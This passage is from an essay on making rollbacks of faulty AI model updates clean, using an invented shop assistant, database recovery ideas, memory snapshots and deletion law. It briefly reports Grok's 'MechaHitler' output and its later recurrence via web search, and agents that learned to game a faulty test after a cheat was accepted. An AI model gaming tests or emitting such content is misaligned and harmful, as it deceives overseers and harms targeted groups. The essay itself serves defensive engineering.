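In the middle row, raw deletion had no measurable effect. Only about a fifth of the secrets could be recovered from the summaries afterwards, but that was also true before the deletion, because summarising had dropped most of the rest. When the memory held raw text instead of summaries, the same attempts recovered 79% and 70%.

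The refund notes would probably survive a summary better than a random code would, because they contain facts that can be paraphrased, such as "Opened software is returnable." Chen and colleagues found that summaries lost some exact strings but kept facts of this kind nearly as well as the raw text did.

Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned records, deleting them, and replacing the secret with a redaction mark all worked. The deletion test used only 50 conversations per setting and counted only word-for-word repetition, so it would have missed a paraphrase of a deleted fact. The researchers also didn't check whether an embedding or a cache still revealed anything after the text was gone.

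To apply any of these remedies, the shop has to know which summaries came from which conversations. At least one commercial service can record this. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a memory bank that saves a new revision whenever a memory changes and can roll a memory back to an earlier revision. Developers can label revisions, for example with the ID of the data source, and search by label. If the shop had labelled each revision with the adapter that was on, its engineers could list every memory the refund adapter had helped to write.

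The rollback function works on one memory at a time, and a single memory can combine facts from several conversations. Rolling it back to its state before day 1 would also remove anything true that the customer has added since. Revisions also expire, by default 365 days after the service creates them. If the assistant rewrote a memory on day 10 that had last changed two years earlier, the service would no longer have the old version. Revisions of a deleted memory remain available for only 48 hours.

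### Restoring the whole memory

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and treats a user's entire memory as one object. The system saves a full snapshot each time the agent writes to memory. A pointer marks the current snapshot, the only one the agent can read. A rollback loads an older snapshot, moves the pointer to it and discards the later versions.

Their test comes close to the never-happened standard. After the agent takes in a whole series of conversations, the researchers ask it to go back to an earlier point and answer questions as if the later conversations had never taken place. They compared restoring the snapshot with three methods that don't restore anything. The scores are F1 on LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations, and the ranges cover three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

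| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Instruction to go back, memory unchanged | 1–3% |
| The same instruction, with the full history in the prompt | 14–21% |
| Search for relevant old notes | 19–29% |
| Restored snapshot | 31–39% |

Instructions may have helped so little in the first row because the models lacked the text they needed. Adding the full history raised the score to between 14% and 21%, but restoring the snapshot still roughly doubled that. Telling a model to disregard something is a poor substitute for removing it from the input, which fits with Vaid's result for the reversed acceptance. Larger models might follow the instruction better.

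Choosing the right snapshot is harder than loading it. ChronoMem lets users describe the snapshot they want in ordinary language, such as "before the Paris trip", but it picked exactly the right version only 20.5% of the time on LoCoMo and 33.4% on a second benchmark. An operator with good logs can avoid this problem by giving the version number directly.

The rollback would also undo good changes, such as the new delivery address from day 9, because ChronoMem keeps a single line of versions and can't merge anything from discarded versions. But it stores each user's memory separately, so the shop could restore the memories of only the few hundred customers with notes about opened software. For those customers, deleting the faulty notes and rewriting the summaries would lose less than a full rollback, if the engineers can find all the copies.

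### Grok and the "MechaHitler" meme

The operator has less control over text on the public web, because they cannot delete it or list who has copied it. A model with a search tool can read that text within minutes after it is published, long before anyone trains on it.

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed instructions that had got into Grok's prompt, and removed them. By the time it launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the name "MechaHitler" had become a meme.

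When users later asked Grok 4 for its surname, it didn't have one, so it searched the internet, according to xAI's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The searches turned up the meme, with what xAI called "undesirable results".

The original cause was a change to the prompt rather than an adapter, and Grok 4 was a new model, not the old one restored. The case is therefore not evidence about whether traces stay in a model's weights after a rollback. It does show that the faulty output could reach a later model through a search, without any trace in the weights. Restoring the earlier model exactly would not have prevented this if that model had searched for the same thing.

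xAI responded with more instructions. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, the new prompt stated that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told the model not to search in such cases. Another line told it not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of "past Grok". Like OpenAI's rule about goblins, these lines are themselves a lasting effect of the original fault, since nobody would have written them otherwise.

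This kind of instruction suits a narrow topic on which the model doesn't need outside sources. But one of the assistant's wrong answers is on the shop's own help page. If the assistant searches that page when customers ask about returns, it will find its old answer presented as official policy. The engineers can't tell it to distrust the page, because the correct rules are supposed to be there, so they have to find the wrong sentence and fix it.

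They can do that on their own site, but not on a consumer forum where a customer has posted the answer or on a site that compares shops' return policies. The source of the text is also harder to trace there than in the memory store, where a label can record which adapter was on. A paraphrase on a forum has no such label, and other companies' assistants may read it too.

### Effects that no store holds

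Some of the update's effects, such as changes an agent has made in outside services, are not in any text that a model will read. Su and colleagues exclude these changes from what ChronoMem can restore, and the same limit applies to every method in this section.

Customers have posted back opened boxes because of the assistant's messages, and the shop has paid their refunds. A manager who saw refund cases close faster in the second week may have moved staff to another team. Code that a programming assistant wrote keeps running after the adapter is removed. If an agent wrote a function that recognises a faulty test, as most of Vaid's agents did after seeing an accepted cheat, and an engineer put that function into a product, it gives the same wrong results there without needing a model.

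Customers' expectations outlast all of the files. Someone who returned an opened game on day 15 may buy another on day 60 because the first return was so easy. When the assistant refuses the second return, the customer will truthfully reply that the shop accepted the last one. That puts the refund adapter's answer back in the prompt, in the customer's words, and the assistant has no grounds for ignoring it. The shop can only compensate, for instance by honouring the promises it made during those 30 days.

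## What clean reversibility would require

Database engineers have had to undo faulty operations since the 1970s, and much of what they learned applies to model updates. A database groups related reads and writes into a transaction. It must keep the effects of a transaction permanently once the transaction commits, but if the transaction aborts, the database gives every item the value it would have had if the transaction had never taken place. Ordinary databases meet this never-happened standard for the data they store.

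### Cascading aborts

Undoing one transaction can require undoing others. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, by Colombo and Pace, gives the example of two simultaneous transfers, one paying 100 euros into an otherwise empty account A and the other moving 90 euros from A to account B. If the first transfer aborts, the second had no money to move, so the database has to abort it too. This is called a cascading abort, and it can spread to every transaction that used the 90 euros.

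If the second transfer has already committed, the database must either leave money in B that never arrived in A or undo a committed transfer, which is supposed to be permanent. To avoid this, databases don't let a transaction commit until every transaction whose results it read has committed. Engineers call a schedule of operations that follows this rule recoverable. A stricter rule lets transactions read only committed results, which prevents cascades entirely but makes the second transfer wait for the first.

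The refund adapter resembles a transaction that ran for 30 days and then aborted. On day 12, before anyone had decided whether to keep it, the shop's engineers trained the German adapter on top of it and put the result into service. That schedule isn't recoverable under the database rule. To make it recoverable, the engineers would have had to keep the German adapter in testing until the shop accepted the refund adapter. Detaching the refund adapter would still have meant retraining the German one, but no customer would have used it yet.

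Databases can enforce these rules because every read and write passes through them. They can't detect the dependency when a person reads one transaction's output on a screen and types it into another. A database can prevent this by holding back output until the transaction commits, but not if the person has to respond before the transaction can finish. Customer-service conversations have this problem because the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply.

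### The output commit problem

In *A survey of rollback-recovery protocols in message-passing systems* (2002), Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in systems that recover from crashes. Such a system periodically saves its state and can log every unpredictable event in between, such as an incoming message. After a crash, it loads a saved state and replays the log. But a cash machine can't take back money it has dispensed. If it restarts from a state before the payment and has no log to replay, its records will be wrong. Before sending any output, the system therefore has to make sure it can recover the state that produced it. This is the output commit problem, and solving it can delay each output until the log is safely stored.

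Output commit keeps a system consistent with what it has already sent, but the shop wants to take back what its assistant sent. Logging each reply before sending it would at least give the shop a complete list of its promises. The shop can prevent a wrong promise only by checking the reply before it goes out.

An AI agent's actions are easier to hold back than its words. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents that use tools, delays an agent's external effects until the system has checked the task against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. Until then, the system can cancel those effects and roll back local changes. Under this design, the assistant could still have told customers that opened software was returnable, but a check against the shop's policy could have stopped the payments.

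### Compensating transactions

Some database transactions run for so long that they hold up others. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting each long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run between the steps. If the saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend the completed steps.

Colombo and Pace describe an online bookshop that takes books out of stock, packs them, charges the customer and arranges a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the customer and unpacks the books, then returns them to stock and emails the customer. If one of these compensations fails, a person takes over. Unlike a rollback, compensation leaves evidence of the original action, because the customer's bank statement shows a charge and a refund. Compensation therefore can't make it as if the action never happened,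 even when every step succeeds.

Designers of AI agents have recently taken up the idea. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that an operator can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier state, but can only partly reverse changes to the outside world. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance by how far someone could compensate for them, and requiring explicit authorisation when no one could. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on prompts to a language model, which may hallucinate. The shop has a similar reason not to let a faulty assistant correct its own mistakes.

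Few working examples exist so far. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents that keep information between tasks. They counted 269 that deal with retrieving stored information and 27 that offer any kind of rollback. The 27 include systems that restore a stored fact or compensate for a half-finished task, so even fewer can undo a payment.

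### Seven conditions

Applied to model updates, these ideas give seven conditions for a clean rollback:

1. Nobody changes the base weights. If engineers merge an adapter or train the base model's biases with it, detaching it may not restore the original model. A checksum is cheap, but the operator gives up the speed of merged weights.
2. Each update has its own file. Otherwise, an operator can't remove one update and keep the rest. The files are small, but running many adapters separately can slow the server down.
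3. Nobody trains on top of an update without recording the dependency and keeping everything needed to redo the training. This prevents the German adapter's problem, in which the remaining weights still reflect the removed update. The cost is storage for data and checkpoints, plus the retraining itself.
4. Routers, running statistics and caches have versions that match the adapters. Without them, a rollback can combine parts that never ran together. The operator has to store old copies and coordinate the teams that maintain each part.
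5. Every output and memory has a record of its provenance, including the adapters that were on and the inputs it came from. Otherwise, the operator can't find what the update produced. Each program that summarises or copies text has to pass this record on.
6. Outputs stay out of training sets until the operator accepts the update. This is the database rule against reading uncommitted results, and it stops a fault from spreading to later models. The cost is older training data.
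7. The operator has a plan to compensate for effects outside the system. Without one, customers bear the cost of the mistake. With one, the operator pays for it in refunds and staff time.

Redoing the training exactly is hard. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) replays a recorded training run without the deleted data, but bit-for-bit equality is guaranteed only if the replay uses the recorded software, hardware and settings. Its experiments used a single GPU and didn't test several deletions in a row. If nobody recorded the run, Rezaei and colleagues' subtraction method needs only the checkpoints that developers routinely save, but its result is approximate.

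Version mismatches can make a rollback worse than the original fault. tianpan.co's *The Rollback That Couldn't* describes engineers who restore last week's prompt because the model invents refund amounts under the new one. But the old prompt refers to a tool that another team has since renamed, and it causes the model to mistake memories written in the new prompt's format for user instructions. Each team finds that its own part works, because the fault is only in the combination.

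Provenance becomes less useful as the system combines more sources. Ding and colleagues note that summaries often lose the record of where their facts came from. Even a complete record can link almost every summary to a faulty adapter. If each conversation has a 5% chance of involving that adapter, a summary of 50 independent conversations has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of depending on it. Recording the source of each fact separately avoids this, but takes more work.

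### The shop's rollback in numbers

Suppose the assistant sent four replies in each of its 60,000 conversations. The numbers below are invented, like the rest of the example. By the end of day 30, the shop has:

- 240,000 replies that customers have received
- 9,000 new or changed memories, of which 400 say that opened software is returnable
- 60,000 training examples, one from each conversation
- two later adapters, for German and for complaints, and a router tuned in the third week
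- 12,000 emails to customers, of which 500 promise a refund for opened software

The table adds the conditions one after another.

| What the shop has in place | What it can now put right |
|---|---|
| Unchanged base weights and a separate adapter file | The base model's answers to new questions |
| Records and materials for retraining | The two later adapters |
| Matching versions of other parts | The router and the caches |
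| Provenance records | The 9,000 memories |
| A hold on training data | The 60,000 training examples, before any model learns from them |
| A compensation plan | The 500 promised refunds |

Detaching the refund adapter alone changes none of the items in the list. The engineers also have to retrain the German and complaints adapters, in that order, and then retune the router.

Without provenance, the engineers could search the memory store for "opened software" and probably find most of the 400 notes, though not every paraphrase. The other 8,600 memories may contain subtler effects, such as a summary that describes a demanding customer as easy to please. With provenance, the engineers can rebuild all 9,000 memories from the customers' own messages and keep the delivery address that one customer gave on day 9.

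If the promised refunds average 40 euros, honouring all 500 costs 20,000 euros. The shop can also use the provenance records to identify whom to contact. Nothing in the table makes customers forget the replies they read or changes what they now expect from the shop.

The hold on training data works only if it lasts long enough. Suppose the shop had accepted the refund adapter after 14 days, released the conversations it was holding, and stopped holding new ones. All 60,000 would have been available for training by the time anyone noticed the fault. If the shop had instead held each conversation for 14 days, it would have released 32,000 and still held 28,000. To keep back all 60,000, it would have had to hold each conversation for more than 30 days, so its newest training data would always have been at least a month old.

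### Comparing the system with a copy that never had the update

An operator can test a rollback against a control system that never had the update. This is a practical version of the ideal execution in Garg and colleagues' definition. From day 1, the shop runs a second copy of its assistant without the refund adapter and gives it the same incoming messages, but doesn't send its replies. After the rollback, the engineers compare three things:

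- the answers both systems give to the same test questions
- the contents of their memory stores and caches
- the models they get by training on each system's data in the same way

The training comparison can reveal traces that the other two miss, such as a trait passed on through harmless-looking text.

Customers respond to what the real assistant tells them, so a copy without the adapter is a better control if it serves its own customers. If the shop randomly assigns a tenth of its customers to that copy, their later messages, ratings and account closures show what would have happened without the update. The update may still affect this group, because people in the two groups may talk to each other and can read the same help page.

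The control group also has to be large enough. If it gets a tenth of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations, it will have 6,000 after 30 days, of which about 60 concern opened software. If 12 of those 60 customers close their accounts, the shop can estimate the closure rate only as 20%, give or take about 10 points. The shop also has to set up the control group before it knows that anything is wrong.

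Random variation limits the test further. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-weight Llama model got a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did the same with LoRA adapters and found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report. Even a fixed model varies a little. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that one model's token probabilities differed between GPUs and batch sizes.

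A range of 0.09 across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the shop trains n models on the restored system's data and n on the control's, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is

0.04 × √(2/n)

For a difference of 0.02 to be twice its standard error, n has to be 32. The shop would therefore need 64 training runs to detect a trace that small with any confidence, and could still miss a smaller one.

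Fixing the random seeds, software and hardware removes most of this noise. If the engineers retrain the German adapter in exactly the same way in both systems, any difference in its weights proves that something else differs. This version of the test is therefore good for confirming that a removal was exact. But the size of the difference is a poor measure of how much an inexact removal matters, because one leftover example changes every later training step.

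### Laws that reach beyond the original data

European data protection law already requires companies to follow up on some data that has left their systems. Under Article 17(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Garg and colleagues quote, a company that published personal data and must now erase it has to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased too. This resembles compensation, since the company has to send notices but doesn't have to guarantee that every copy disappears.

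Garg and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring a company to delete personal data but not the results of processing it. They also cite Article 7, under which withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had illegally collected data from Facebook users, covered "any algorithms or equations" that came even partly from that data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

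A later case concerned Everalbum, the company behind a photo app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition automatically for most users and kept deactivated users' photos despite promising to delete them. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete every model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, and to confirm this in a sworn statement. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021) reports that the app had closed by then, but the company was still operating under the name Paravision.

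"In part" sets no minimum, so the order works much like a cascading abort. Suppose the shop had trained its refund adapter on support conversations it had no right to use. A similar order would clearly cover that adapter, and arguably the German adapter too, because its training depended on the refund adapter's results. It is less clear whether the order would cover a model trained only on the assistant's replies.

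The FTC may use this remedy less in future. In Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, Commissioner Mark Meador says that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though still available, and that a remedy has to solve the actual problem.

### Restored behaviour or no trace

Some operators will reasonably say that seven conditions are too many and that a rollback has succeeded once the assistant gives the right answers again. Work on crash recovery offers some support for a modest goal. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, the recovered state need not be one the system was ever in, as long as it could have occurred in a correct run.

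Garg and colleagues take a stricter approach to personal data, which they call "leave no trace". Behavioural tests cover only the questions someone thought to ask. If the restored assistant answers 300 test questions correctly, its true error rate could still be about 1%. A trace that is harmless today can also matter later, when engineers train a new model on the stored data. And if a company obtained data illegally, it could restore its model's old behaviour and still face the complaint that it is profiting from that data.

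I think the goal should depend on why the operator is removing the update. If the update was an honest mistake, like the refund rule, it is probably enough that the system answers correctly, its memories are corrected and its training data is clean. If someone poisoned the update on purpose, or trained it on data they had no right to use, the operator has much more reason to retrain everything that depended on it, including parts that test well.

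The never-happened standard would erase every internal record, including those that compensation depends on, which could also leave the shop worse off. Elnozahy and colleagues call a state inconsistent if it shows a message as received but never sent. If the shop deletes all trace of the refund adapter, 500 customers will still have emails promising refunds, but the shop will have no record of sending them. Its staff would treat honest customers as mistaken or dishonest.

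The shop has other reasons to keep records. Engineers need them to find out why nobody noticed the fault for 30 days, and courts may need them as evidence. The Everalbum order lets the company keep material that the law requires it to preserve, including evidence for pending lawsuits. The company must tell the FTC what it is keeping and which legal obligation applies, then confirm within 30 days after the obligation ends that it has deleted the material. The order also requires it to keep records of customers' complaints and refund requests.

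An operator can follow the same practice without an order. It can move the adapter, the affected logs and the incident report to an archive that no model can search or train on, and record why it is keeping each item and when it will delete it.
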